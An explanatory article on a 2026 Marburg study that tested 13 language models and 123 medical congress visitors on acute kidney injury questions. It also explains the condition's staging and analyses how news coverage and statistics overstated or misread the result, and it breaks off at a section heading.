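# The Marburg study of language models and doctors on acute kidney injury, and the evidence on diagnosis

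## Acute kidney injury, language models and the news reports of April 2026

The Marburg study compared artificial intelligence (AI) systems with medical students and doctors on a multiple-choice test about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Russ, Bedenbender and colleagues (2026), in *Potential of large language models for rapid clinical information support*, put the same 15 questions to 13 large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and to 123 visitors at a German medical congress. The models averaged 90% and the visitors 49%. Within three weeks, a news agency had reported this result alongside a second study by a US team, and news outlets were soon reporting that AI passes medical tests but falls short in real diagnosis. The Marburg team tested only knowledge, so the evidence on how well models diagnose comes from other research.

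### The kidneys and creatinine

The kidneys remove waste from the blood into the urine and keep minerals such as sodium, potassium, calcium and phosphate at the levels the body needs. One of these wastes is creatinine, which comes from the muscles. *Understanding Your Kidneys*, from the Kidney Foundation of Canada, explains that creatinine in the blood rises as kidney function falls. Because muscles produce creatinine at a fairly steady rate, a rise over a few days usually means that the kidneys are clearing less of it.

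Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a loss of kidney function over hours or days, which doctors recognise by rising creatinine or falling urine output. The name confuses people because, as Patient.info's *Akute Nierenverletzung* points out, "injury" suggests a fall or a blow, but the kidneys usually stop working properly because the person is already ill with something else. The same page adds that recovery is more likely the earlier doctors detect the condition. Some patients never recover fully and develop chronic kidney disease, a lasting loss of function that affects roughly 11–15% of people worldwide and raises the risk of death.

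AKI is common in hospitals, though estimates vary a good deal. Russ and colleagues put it at about 10–15% of people admitted to hospital and up to half of those who need intensive care. The clinical overview *Acute Kidney Injury* gives lower figures, up to 7% of admissions and 30% in intensive care. The estimates differ partly because patient groups differ and partly because researchers count cases differently. They find more AKI when they look at urine output as well as creatinine, and they do not all agree on what to take as a patient's normal creatinine level.

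### Definition, stages and causes

The standard definition dates from 2012 and comes from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), an international organisation that writes guidelines for kidney medicine. *Acute Kidney Injury in Critically Ill Children* gives it in compact form. A patient has AKI if any one of these holds:

- creatinine has risen by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), or 26.5 micromoles per litre (μmol/L), within 48 hours
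- creatinine has reached at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline, meaning the usual level, within seven days
- urine output has stayed below about 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours.

For an adult of 70 kg, the urine threshold comes to 35 mL an hour, or about a glassful over six hours.

KDIGO then grades severity in three stages. The thresholds below are those that *Predictive model for acute kidney injury in critical patients with pulmonary embolism* used for patients in intensive care.

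| Stage | Creatinine | Urine output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–1.9 times baseline, or a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours | below 0.5 mL/kg per hour for 6–12 hours |
| 2 | 2.0–2.9 times baseline | below 0.5 mL/kg per hour for 12 hours or more |
| 3 | at least 3 times baseline, or a level of 4.0 mg/dL (353.6 μmol/L) or more, or the start of dialysis | below 0.3 mL/kg per hour for 24 hours or more, or no urine for 12 hours |

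Dialysis, in which a machine or the lining of the abdomen filters the blood, puts a patient in stage 3 regardless of other measurements.

Rules like these are mechanical enough for ordinary software to apply. *pyAKI* describes an open-source program that stages AKI from patient data, using urine output, creatinine and the need for dialysis. The hard part for its developers was defining the baseline, the earlier value with which most creatinine rules compare the current one. Timing is also a problem, because creatinine can still be normal straight after the damage, when a drop in urine output may be the only sign.

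The Marburg questions are based on the 2012 guideline, which KDIGO is now replacing. KDIGO's *Acute Kidney Injury* describes the 2026 draft as the first major update since then, and the public review was open until 11 May (KDIGO, 2026). The draft defines AKI as one or more abnormalities of kidney function or structure that arose within seven days, "in the appropriate clinical context". Signs of structural damage would therefore count alongside creatinine and urine, so the 2012 thresholds would no longer cover the whole definition. The draft also suggests a second blood marker, cystatin C, when creatinine is less accurate.

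The 2012 criteria establish that the kidneys are failing and how badly. They leave open why. Doctors sort the causes into three groups by where the trouble lies:

- Prerenal causes lie upstream of the kidneys, where too little blood reaches them. Heavy bleeding, dehydration and a failing heart can all do this.
- Intrinsic causes damage the kidney tissue itself. Examples are a toxic drug, inflammation, or a shortage of blood that has lasted long enough to kill cells.
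- Postrenal causes lie downstream, where something blocks the outflow of urine, such as a stone, a tumour or an enlarged prostate.

Several can act at once. The treatments differ, and in some patients the right treatment for one cause does nothing for another.

### From a definition to a diagnosis

In an invented example, a man of 74 who weighs 80 kg comes to hospital after three days of vomiting and diarrhoea. He has been taking ibuprofen for back pain, and for a year or two he has had trouble passing urine. His creatinine is 2.1 mg/dL, up from 1.0 when his family doctor happened to measure it five days earlier. In his first eight hours on the ward he passes 240 mL of urine.

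A short description of a patient like this one, written for teaching or testing, is called a vignette. The man's creatinine has risen to 2.1 times its earlier level in less than seven days, which meets the definition of AKI and falls in stage 2. His urine output is 240 ÷ 8 ÷ 80, or 0.375 mL per kilogram per hour. It has been below 0.5 for more than six hours but less than twelve, which is stage 1. The worse of the two stages applies, so he has stage 2 AKI. Anyone who remembers the table can work this out without knowing what caused the injury.

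Finding the cause is harder, because the vignette contains a possible cause from every group. Three days of vomiting and diarrhoea may have left him so short of fluid that too little blood reaches his kidneys. Ibuprofen can make that worse by narrowing the small vessels that feed the kidney's filters, and it can also inflame the kidney tissue directly. His trouble passing urine suggests an enlarged prostate, which may have blocked the flow of urine completely. This list of possible causes is called the differential diagnosis, and it determines what the doctor checks next. A doctor who considers only dehydration will put up a drip and wait, but one who has thought of a blockage will ask for an ultrasound scan of the bladder and kidneys, which takes a few minutes.

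Suppose the scan shows 900 mL of urine in the bladder and both kidneys swollen from the back-pressure. The drip alone would not relieve the blockage, so the doctor drains the bladder with a catheter, a thin tube, and the man's creatinine falls over the next few days. The final diagnosis, the one condition named once the findings are in, is AKI caused by an enlarged prostate.

An examiner could write very different questions about this man's case. Asking for the stage of his kidney injury tests recall and a little arithmetic. Asking for the cause after giving the scan result is fairly easy, because the scan largely points to the answer. Listing every condition worth considering from only the first few sentences of the case is much harder, and the answers are harder to mark because two good doctors may produce somewhat different lists. Offering five options makes the task easier again, because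 the right answer is among them. "AI did well on a kidney case" could therefore refer to any of these tests, and much of the confusion in the news coverage came from treating them as the same.

### The paper and the university's announcement

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Further training teaches it to answer questions in ordinary language. The KDIGO thresholds have been public since 2012 and probably appear many times in the text that models learn from.

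*Scientific Reports* published the Marburg paper on 2 April 2026. The congress visitors had taken the test almost a year earlier, between 3 and 6 May 2025, and the models were the versions available in April 2025. Russ and colleagues write that their results reflect "factual knowledge recall under standardized test conditions" rather than real-world decisions or patient outcomes, and that the test did not capture higher-order clinical reasoning.

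The Marburg researchers do comment on clinical decisions. They write in their discussion that current models cannot yet make such decisions safely on their own, and in their conclusion they list a lack of "contextual reasoning" among the models' limitations. These judgements may well be fair, but the 15 questions tested neither of them, and the researchers cite another group's earlier work for the remark about safe decisions. A journalist could come away from the paper thinking that the team had found models to be good at facts and poor at judgement, when it had tested only their knowledge of facts.

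The university's announcement had a bolder headline. The life-science news portal Bionity posted the announcement on 23 April, machine-translated from German, as *AI language models outperform medical specialists* (2026). "Specialists" overstates the group's expertise, since more than a third were students and only three people gave nephrology (kidney medicine) as their field. The word may be partly due to the translation.

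The text under the headline is more careful. According to the announcement, models can now reproduce guideline knowledge very reliably when the questions come in a standard form, but a good score does not mean that they can or should make clinical decisions independently. Ivica Grgic, a nephrologist and one of the paper's authors, stresses that human judgement and clinical experience remain crucial. Philipp Russ, who led the study, sees the speed at which models supply facts as an opportunity for everyday practice, but cautions that they can produce false content, lack empathy, and do not see, hear or feel what troubles a person. The study had no results about diagnosis, so neither of them mentions any.

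### How two studies became one story

That result came from a study that Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* on 13 April. They gave language models written cases a piece at a time. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at generating a differential diagnosis.

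Xinhua's *Why can't AI serve as qualified doctors despite high test scores?* (2026) is the earliest known report to link the two studies. The Chinese state news agency filed it from Berlin on 22 April, and no earlier German report making the link has been found. Xinhua's reporter gave each study its own institution and date, but contrasted the promising Marburg scores, under a heading about a "straight-A student", with the disappointing American results, under one about a "weak link" in clinical reasoning.

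Xinhua reported that every model's differential diagnosis was inadequate in over 80% of attempts, and that the models therefore often could not reliably determine the most likely cause. It left out the models' high accuracy on the final diagnosis, which casts doubt on the second claim. In the invented case, a model might leave the prostate off its first list of possible causes and still identify it correctly after seeing the scan results.

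Xinhua also left out Russ's caveats. Its quotation from him matches the opening of his statement in the university's announcement, allowing for translation, so the reporter very likely worked from that text, which must have been out by 22 April. The quotation stops just before Russ turns to the limits of the models. The article instead takes its caution from the American study and from Jens Kleesiek, who directs an institute for AI in medicine at Essen University Hospital. Kleesiek was speaking on 18 April at the opening of the 2026 congress of the German Society of Internal Medicine, the society at whose 2025 congress the Marburg team had run its test. His remarks were about digital systems in hospitals generally, not the Marburg result.

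iChongqing, a site based in the Chinese city of Chongqing, reposted the same Xinhua text on 23 April as *Why Can't AI Serve as Qualified Doctors Despite High Test Scores?* (2026). Pattaya Mail, a Thai newspaper, ran a shorter version, *AI outperforms humans in medical tests but falls short in real-world diagnosis*. Its headline ends with "study finds", although the article covers two studies. Directly after the Marburg scores, the article says that the models still lack the clinical judgement that real medical care requires, and only later does it call the American work a separate study. Anyone who stopped reading before then would have credited the Marburg team with a finding about diagnosis.

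The term "real-world" is wrong for both studies, because no model in either dealt with an actual patient. The American team used 29 standardised written cases. The contrast between 90% in one study and a failure rate above 80% in the other cannot be attributed to the step from knowledge to diagnosis, because the studies also differed in topic, models, question format and marking. To isolate that step, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of question about the same patients.

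## The knowledge test: 13 models and 123 congress visitors

Other groups had already tested language models on questions about kidney medicine, but Russ and colleagues found no systematic comparison of several models and a group of medical professionals on the same practice-oriented cases. They set out to make one at the 131st annual congress of the German Society of Internal Medicine (DGIM), which brought about 9,000 people to Wiesbaden for four days in May 2025. The models took the test first, and visitors to the congress could then try to beat them.

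### A stand in the exhibition area

Two laptops stood in front of a large screen displaying the question "Are you smarter than AI?" Nobody staffed the stand, but visitors could call for technical help. Participants ticked a box to give consent and completed the online survey only once. Russ and colleagues told visitors that 13 language models had just completed the same test. They presented it as a contest to get people to notice the stand and take part. Over the four days, 123 people finished, about one in 73 congress attendees.

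The participants chose to take part by walking up to a screen about AI, so they may have been more interested in the technology, or more confident in their knowledge of kidneys, than the average internist.

The congress had an area for new technology called DGIM Futur. According to a press release from DGIM (2025), its exhibits included a robot that helps emergency patients check in and a booth where an avatar interviews them. Ivica Grgic, the nephrologist on the Marburg team, had launched the area the year before. It is unclear whether the quiz was among these exhibits, because the Marburg paper describes its location only as a partly separate section of the exhibition.

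After the last question, each visitor guessed how well the models had done on average, and then saw a bar chart with their own score in orange and the models' scores in blue. An example chart in the paper shows a visitor with 14 points, ahead of four models. This was presumably a demonstration, since the best human score in the results is 13.

### Two cases and 15 questions

Two internists, one of them also a nephrologist, wrote the test. Both had taught students and qualified doctors. They closely followed the 138-page 2012 KDIGO guideline and added facts about the kidneys that medical training routinely covers. The study team then checked every question for agreement with the guideline, clear wording, suitable difficulty and a single best answer. The team revised the questions until all its members agreed, but no one outside the team reviewed them.

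Visitors read a short vignette and answered five questions, then read a second vignette and answered ten more. Some questions were about the patient, while others were unrelated to the case, so visitors could earn part of the score without using the patient's details. Each correct answer earned one point. Both the visitors and the models worked in German.

All 15 were single-best-answer questions, meaning multiple choice with exactly one option counted as correct. In an invented example, a patient's creatinine has risen from 0.9 to 2.9 mg/dL in six days, and the options are no acute kidney injury, stage 1, stage 2 and stage 3. The right answer is stage 3, because the level has more than tripled. Someone who remembers that a threefold rise is serious, but not the guideline's cutoff between stages 2 and 3, has to guess between those two options.

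This format makes marking simple because each answer is either right or wrong, and the same answer key applies to chief physicians and chatbots.

Random guessing would also earn some points in this format. The article does not state how many options each question had, but with the usual four or five, guessing would earn between three and four of the 15 points on average. Each answer changed a score by 6.7 percentage points, so a model with 93% had made one mistake.

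### Who took the test

Russ and colleagues wanted a cross-section of internists and of students who might go into internal medicine. Of the 123 people who finished, 44 were medical students and 79 were doctors. The doctors came from every level of a hospital career:

- 29 were residents, who are qualified doctors still training in a specialty
- 31 were board-certified specialists
- 12 were attending physicians, senior doctors who supervise others
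- 7 were chief physicians, who run a department.

The participants were 56 women, 59 men and eight people who did not give their gender. Sixty-seven of the doctors worked in internal medicine and six in general practice. The other six named a different field or none.

Internal medicine covers the heart, the lungs, the gut, the blood and much else, and only three of the 67 internists named nephrology as their subspecialty. The Marburg researchers defend testing such a mixed group because AKI occurs in every branch of internal medicine, so any internist should know it well. That seems a fair expectation, but the comparison was largely between models and doctors who treat AKI alongside many other conditions. It tells us very little about how kidney specialists would have done, since the article gives no separate score for those three, and three people would be too few to judge by.

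### Which models took it, and how

The researchers chose a mix of commercial and openly available models with different designs and training methods. Six came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.5, o3-mini and o3-mini-high). Two came from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental) and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek (V3 and R1). The others were Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Grok-3 from xAI and Mistral Small 3.1 from the French company Mistral AI. All are general-purpose models, and the study used their April 2025 versions.

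The Marburg team counted two versions of the same OpenAI model, o3-mini and o3-mini-high, as separate entries among its 13. OpenAI describes o3-mini as a reasoning model, a type trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. In ChatGPT, the standard version ran at medium reasoning effort, while o3-mini-high took a little longer and gave better answers. Free users could try the standard version by pressing a button marked "Reason", but only paying users could choose o3-mini-high.

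Russ and colleagues sent each model the whole test in a single message, with both vignettes, all 15 questions and the instruction "Please answer the questions and provide an overview of your answer options." They used each company's own app or its programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model. They left all settings at their defaults and ran each model once. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second run might have produced a slightly different score. A one-point gap between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

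### The models' scores

The models averaged 13.5 points out of 15, which is the 90% of the headlines.

| Model | Company | Score out of 15 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15 | 100% |
| o3-mini-high | OpenAI | 15 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 15 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 15 | 100% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 14 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Google | 14 | 93% |
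| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 14 | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 14 | 93% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral AI | 14 | 93% |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 13 | 87% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 11 | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 11 | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 11 | 73% |

Ten of the 13 models made two mistakes or fewer, and the other three made four each. Those three gave 12 of the 19 wrong answers, out of 195 answers in total. The article reports total scores rather than the answers to each question, so it is hard to tell whether the models got the same questions wrong. That would matter to a doctor who wanted to check one model against another, because the comparison would not reveal a mistake that both models made.

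OpenAI made all three of the weakest models and two of the four that got full marks. In the spring of 2025, someone who said "I asked ChatGPT" could have used a model that answered every question on this test correctly or one that missed more than a quarter of them. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-4.5, released in 2025, scored the same as GPT-4 from 2023, while GPT-4o, which came out between them, got full marks.

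Reasoning models had no clear advantage. DeepSeek V3, which answers directly, got one more question right than R1, the same company's reasoning model, and GPT-4o also reached 15 without extra reasoning. This may be because answering a question about a guideline threshold mostly requires having learned the threshold, and intermediate steps help little with that. The test was also too easy to separate most of the models, since several got full marks.

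### The visitors' scores

The visitors averaged 7.3 points (49%), with a median of 7 points (47%). The table gives the median for each career stage and the range containing the middle half of scores.

| Career stage | People | Median score | Middle half of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 44 | 43% | 22–67% |
| Residents | 29 | 47% | 40–70% |
| Specialists | 31 | 53% | 40–60% |
| Attending physicians | 12 | 47% | 33–47% |
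| Chief physicians | 7 | 47% | 40–67% |
| All visitors | 123 | 47% | 40–67% |

Including the students did not lower the visitors' result by much. Every group of doctors had a median of 47% or 53% (seven or eight questions out of 15), so comparing the models with the doctors alone would have given much the same result.

Scores differed little between career stages, with a gap of a question and a half between the best group and the worst. Russ and colleagues compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether any group tends to rank higher than the others. It gave a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the groups knew the same amount, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 64% of the time. The researchers attribute the result to small groups, large differences within each group and the informal setting, and do not conclude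 that a student knows as much about AKI as a chief physician.

Scores varied widely within groups, especially among the students. A quarter of the students scored about three points or fewer, roughly what they could have got by guessing. Another quarter scored ten or more, level with the top quarter of the chief physicians. Perhaps some students had only just started their degree and others had revised kidney medicine for an examination, but the article does not give their year of study. The attending physicians' scores varied least, with half between five and seven points, but there were only 12 attending physicians.

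Twenty of the 123 visitors (16%) scored at least 11 out of 15, matching or beating GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The other 103 scored lower than every model. Ten of the 20 scored at least 12, which beat all three of those models. The best visitor scored 13 and would have tied with Grok-3 for tenth place among the models.

### Speed, and what the visitors expected

The visitors took the test during a busy congress and needed 7.3 minutes on average, the same number as their average score. Half of them needed between 5.4 and 9 minutes. The average works out to less than half a minute per question, including the time to read the two cases and, it seems, to fill in the items about their gender and career.

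Russ and colleagues report that ChatGPT took about half a minute, which is about 15 times as fast as the average visitor. They do not specify which of the six OpenAI models this was. They give no times for the other companies' systems, saying only that models in general needed a fraction of the time people did.

The Marburg researchers think this speed could be useful where time and staff are short, as in emergency departments, on night shifts and in rural clinics. But a doctor there would save less time than the comparison suggests, because the half-minute covers only the time the model took to answer the test. The cases it received were already written up, with the question and possible answers attached. On a ward, a doctor who wants a model's help must first examine the patient, decide which details matter and type them in, then read the reply and judge whether it is right.

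As a group, the visitors accurately predicted how well the models would do. Their guesses of the models' average score averaged 13.4 points, and the true figure was 13.5. They had just answered about half the questions correctly themselves, and they expected the models to get nearly all of them right. Individual guesses had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 2.5 points, so many visitors were well off. The contest format may also have raised the guesses, since visitors could assume that a stand would feature models that were good at the task.

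### Other prompts and changing models

The researchers later repeated the test with three different prompts (the instructions a model receives along with the questions). One was neutral, one gave the model a role to play, and one pointed it towards the guideline. Most models did about as well as before.

Russ and colleagues single out Mistral Small 3.1 as the exception. It made one mistake in the main test, but answered all 15 questions correctly when they told it to respond as an experienced physician would in a life-or-death situation. However, a model's score can change by one question between two runs with identical instructions. To show that the new prompt made the difference, the researchers would have had to repeat the test many times with each wording and compare the average scores.

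By the time of the follow-up, the companies had withdrawn several of the April 2025 versions and updated others. A different score under a new prompt might therefore have come from the prompt or from a change in the model. The Marburg researchers point this out and ask readers to treat the comparison with caution.

Model turnover affects the main results too. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, although developers could still use it through the programming interface at that point. *Scientific Reports* published the Marburg paper seven weeks after the removal date, so doctors who read that GPT-4o had answered every question correctly could no longer try it in ChatGPT. Russ and colleagues recommend that future studies use version-locked models, which stay fixed so that others can repeat the test, but they acknowledge that a locked version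 soon stops being the one people use.

### How the researchers interpret the result

The Marburg team thinks language models are useful for looking up facts and helping doctors manage information. In the university's announcement, which Bionity carried, Philipp Russ also hopes that models could leave doctors more time for attention, care and human closeness if people use them correctly. The test could not examine this because it did not involve patients or observe doctors at work.

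The claims in the paper itself are narrower. Russ and colleagues take the scores to reflect factual recall and present them as "exploratory evidence of performance differences rather than proof of clinical effectiveness". They regard the role of language models in routine care as still undefined.

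## How much the Marburg scores prove

The models answered far more of the 15 questions correctly than the visitors did, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The scores are much weaker evidence about which model is best, because a test this short can hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one. It is also unclear whether the visitors' 49% reflects what doctors know about AKI or only what they can remember in seven minutes in an exhibition hall.

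### The gap between models and visitors

Russ and colleagues ran statistical tests on the differences between career stages but not on the difference between models and people, which can be tested using their published figures. The 13 models averaged 13.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the 123 visitors averaged 7.3, with a standard deviation of 2.9. Dividing each standard deviation by the square root of the group's size gives the uncertainty of its average, about 0.42 points for the models and 0.26 for the visitors. The uncertainty of the 6.2-point gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.49 points. The gap is more than 12 times as large, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 5.2 to 7.2 points.

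This calculation treats the 13 models as independent, which is generous, since six came from one company and two of those were versions of the same model. But the conclusion hardly depends on that assumption, because the gap would still be 3.7 points if every model had done only as well as the three weakest.

Lucky guessing cannot explain the models' scores either. Someone guessing every answer would reach 11 points about once in 9,000 attempts if each question had four options, and about once in 80,000 if each had five.

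Guessing probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because test-takers who know fewer answers gain more from it. If a test-taker either knows an answer or picks at random from four options, a score of 49% means knowing about 32% of the answers, and a score of 90% means knowing about 87%. The gap in knowledge would then be 55 percentage points, compared with 41 in the scores. This correction is rough, because real test-takers can often rule out an option or two.

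### Why the ranking of the models is uncertain

A model's score on 15 questions is an estimate of how often it would answer similar questions correctly. The paper reports no margin of error, but the standard exact method for proportions gives the following ranges.

| Score out of 15 | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 78–100% |
| 14 | 93% | 68–99.8% |
| 13 | 87% | 60–98% |
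| 11 | 73% | 45–92% |

The top row shows how the method works. A model that was right 78% of the time in the long run would get 15 out of 15 in about one test in 40 (0.78 to the 15th power is roughly 0.025). One in 40 is the usual cutoff for calling a result too unlikely, so 78% is the lowest long-run rate consistent with a perfect score. A model with a long-run rate of 90% would get a perfect score about one time in five.

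The ranges for 15 and 11 points overlap, but overlap alone can't show whether one model is better, because all the models answered the same questions. A paired test accounts for this by looking only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. GPT-4o got everything right and GPT-4 missed four questions, so they differed on four, all in GPT-4o's favour. If the two were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either model, and the chance of all four favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. The usual threshold is below 0.05, which would take at least six differing questions, all favouring the same model. The largest gap between any two scores is four points, so the test does not establish that any of the 13 models is better than another.

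The models may still have differed in ability. Three of the 13 made four or more mistakes. If every model had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, a given model would make that many mistakes about 6% of the time, and three or more of the 13 would do so in only about 3% of such tests. This suggests that the weak scores were not all bad luck. However, the calculation assumes that models make their mistakes independently, and these three may not have, since they all came from OpenAI.

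Running each model only once makes the ranking even less reliable, even as a measure of performance on these 15 questions alone. A model that always answers 13 of them correctly and gets each of the other two right half the time would score 15 in a quarter of runs, 14 in half and 13 in a quarter. In the Marburg results, that model could have tied for first place or finished tenth. The researchers also sent all the questions in one message, so each model produced its later answers from text that included its earlier ones. If one mistake made another more likely, the true margins of error are wider than those in the table.

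Repeating the runs would average out this randomness, but 15 questions still would not represent the whole of AKI. By the usual sample-size formula, it takes several hundred questions to distinguish a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

### What raised or lowered the visitors' scores

The laptop stand was a poor place to measure what doctors know, but not all of its faults favoured the models. The study did not measure any of these effects, so the direction given for each one below is a judgement.

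| Circumstance | Likely effect on the visitors' average | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Busy hall, no consequences for a poor score | Lower | Wider |
| Students made up 36% of the group | Slightly lower | Slightly wider |
| Only three participants were kidney specialists | Lower than for a specialist group | Wider |
| Participants chose to enter a contest against AI | Probably higher | Narrower |
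| Colleagues or the internet may have helped | Higher | Narrower |
| The results include only people who finished | Probably higher | Narrower |

Russ and colleagues acknowledge that nobody watched the stand continuously, so visitors could have inflated their scores by working together or searching online. This probably did not happen much, because visitors averaged half a minute per question, which left little time to look things up, and nobody scored above 13. Anyone copying from one of the better chatbots would probably have got 14 or 15.

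Distraction is the more serious worry. The researchers note that motivation and concentration may have varied, and that a busy conference differs from a formal examination or from treating a patient. A doctor who misreads a creatinine value between two lectures might well read it correctly on the ward. But distraction could explain the whole gap only if it made the average visitor miss six questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Even if it accounted for three, which seems a lot, the visitors would have averaged 10.3 points in a quiet room, still below the weakest models.

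The shortage of kidney specialists is harder to dismiss, but the researchers' argument that any internist should know about AKI has good support. *An educational approach to improve outcomes in acute kidney injury (AKI)*, by Xu, Baines and colleagues, summarises a British national enquiry which found that many patients with AKI are never under a nephrologist's care and that most did not receive the best treatment. Other internists' knowledge of AKI therefore matters to patients.

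This justifies asking internists these questions, but the result is still not a comparison with experts. The justification also doesn't apply to 56 of the 123 visitors who took part, who were students, general practitioners or people who named another field or none.

### Why students did about as well as chief physicians

The test for differences between career stages gave a p-value of 0.64, which means only that the data contain no clear sign of a difference. With seven chief physicians, 44 students and an overall standard deviation of 2.9 points, the true difference between those two groups would have to be more than three points for a simple comparison to detect it four times out of five. A study of this size would usually miss an average advantage of two questions for chief physicians, which is sizeable on a 15-question test. Russ and colleagues state that they did not design the study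 to test hypotheses of this sort.

Still, a test of medical knowledge should ideally separate department heads from students, and this one did not. The spread of the scores is evidence against one possible explanation, that the questions were so erratic that scores were mostly luck. If every visitor had had the same 49% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation would have been about 1.9 points. It was 2.9, so some visitors did know more than others, but their knowledge did not follow their rank.

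A survey in Brazil points to a more likely explanation. For *Medical students’ and health professionals’ knowledge regarding acute kidney injury* (2022), Samaan, Aoike and colleagues sent a questionnaire by phone to final-year students, doctors other than nephrologists, nurses and pharmacists in São Paulo, and received 424 valid responses. Among students and residents, 87.5% recognised a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours as a sign of AKI, compared with 58.6% of practising physicians outside surgery. The same physicians were often better than the students and residents at recognising drugs that can damage the kidneys, such as the antibiotics gentamicin (81% against 63%) and vancomycin (95% against 74%).

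Students have recently studied definitions, while practising doctors know the drugs they prescribe. The two groups could therefore get similar totals for different reasons on a test that mixes guideline facts with practical questions. The Marburg totals cannot rule this out. Separate results for each question would help, as would a larger group of kidney specialists. If specialists scored 14 or 15, the test would clearly be measuring knowledge of kidney medicine. The three who took part scored at most 13, but three are too few to show whether it does.

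### How doctors score on other AKI tests

Other surveys suggest that 49% is not an unusually poor result. In the closest match, Xu and colleagues tested doctors of all grades at two large British teaching hospitals, in Leicester and Derby, in 2011. They also used 15 multiple-choice questions on AKI, each with five options, in the format of the Royal College of Physicians examinations. The 319 doctors in the analysis averaged 44%, with a standard deviation of 17.6 percentage points, compared with about 19 points for the Marburg visitors.

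The British doctors, by contrast, answered on digital keypads in organised sessions, and the researchers marked unanswered questions as wrong. Ninety-four percent said they had been taught about AKI before. The group still averaged less than 50%, which makes it hard to attribute the Marburg result mainly to the exhibition hall, though the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

In *Impact of a Short Educational Session on Early Diagnosis and Management*, Rout, Mishra and colleagues (2024) tested 110 resident doctors at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India, excluding anyone who had worked in nephrology in the previous year. The residents had 20 minutes to answer open questions, such as "What is the definition of AKI?", and averaged 51.4%, similar to the Marburg visitors' 49%. Guessing could gain them little because they had no options to choose from, so their score probably represents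 more knowledge than the visitors' score does.

The 18 internal medicine residents in that group averaged 67.4%, so half marks may not be typical of internists. They may have scored higher than the Marburg doctors because of the questions, the calmer setting or their daily work, but the two studies give no way to tell these explanations apart.

After a 30-minute lecture, the Indian residents took the same test again and averaged 76.0%, and those in internal medicine averaged 84.7%. Some of the improvement was short-term memory, as they had just heard the material and had seen the questions less than an hour before. Even so, it shows that doctors can quickly close much of a gap in factual knowledge, so a large difference in recall on one test may reflect facts that a doctor could relearn in half an hour.

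Scores also depend heavily on the questions asked. *Assessment of Knowledge and Practice Gaps* audited 102 doctors on kidney injury after injections of contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels visible on scans. The doctors averaged 3.61 out of 4 on its knowledge score, also 90%, and 89.2% knew the KDIGO definition. But only half knew that patients should temporarily stop taking ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, before receiving contrast, as the audit standard required. Just 44.1% identified suitable fluid treatment for patients with heart failure. Depending on the questions selected, the same results could suggest that these doctors knew nearly everything about AKI or that half of them lacked basic knowledge.

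The British project also gives reason to doubt that test scores closely reflect the care patients receive. Over a year, the hospitals ran 17 teaching sessions, offered an online course and sent specialists to the wards to discuss patients with junior doctors. The average score rose to 47.3%, an increase small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.06). But in Leicester, the share of audited patients with severe AKI who had a kidney ultrasound within 24 hours rose from 20.8% to 53.6%.

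These audits covered only 24 patients before the project and 28 after it, with no comparison group, and the Leicester admissions unit had introduced an electronic alert for AKI in the meantime. Perhaps the alert caused most of the improvement. Either way, more doctors ordered the right scan, though their scores on multiple-choice questions about AKI did not clearly improve.

### How well the questions measure knowledge

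Russ and colleagues list the lack of formal validation among their study's limitations. Validation means checking that a test measures what its writers intend, for example by trying it on people of known ability and dropping questions that strong candidates miss as often as weak ones. The Marburg team checked the wording and agreed on the answers among themselves. For the Indian questionnaire, Rout and colleagues also asked five residents whether it was easy to understand and five nephrologists from other parts of the country whether it covered the right material.

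The visitors' scores give a rough estimate of how consistently the Marburg test ranks people. Kuder–Richardson 21, a standard formula that uses the average, the standard deviation and the number of questions, puts this consistency at about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Examiners usually aim for 0.8 or more when a test decides whether a candidate passes. A score of 0.6 is good enough for comparing the averages of large groups, but a visitor who got nine questions right did not necessarily know more than one who got seven.

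An unclear question or a disputed answer would have affected everyone, but not necessarily equally. The answer key closely follows the KDIGO guideline, and the single-best-answer format gives credit for only one choice. A doctor who treats patients somewhat differently, for a good local reason, could therefore lose a point that a model gains by reproducing the guideline's wording. Yet KDIGO's page *Acute Kidney Injury* cautions that its recommendations "are not intended to define a standard of care" and that practice will appropriately vary with patients' needs and available resources.

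### Whether the new guideline would change the answers

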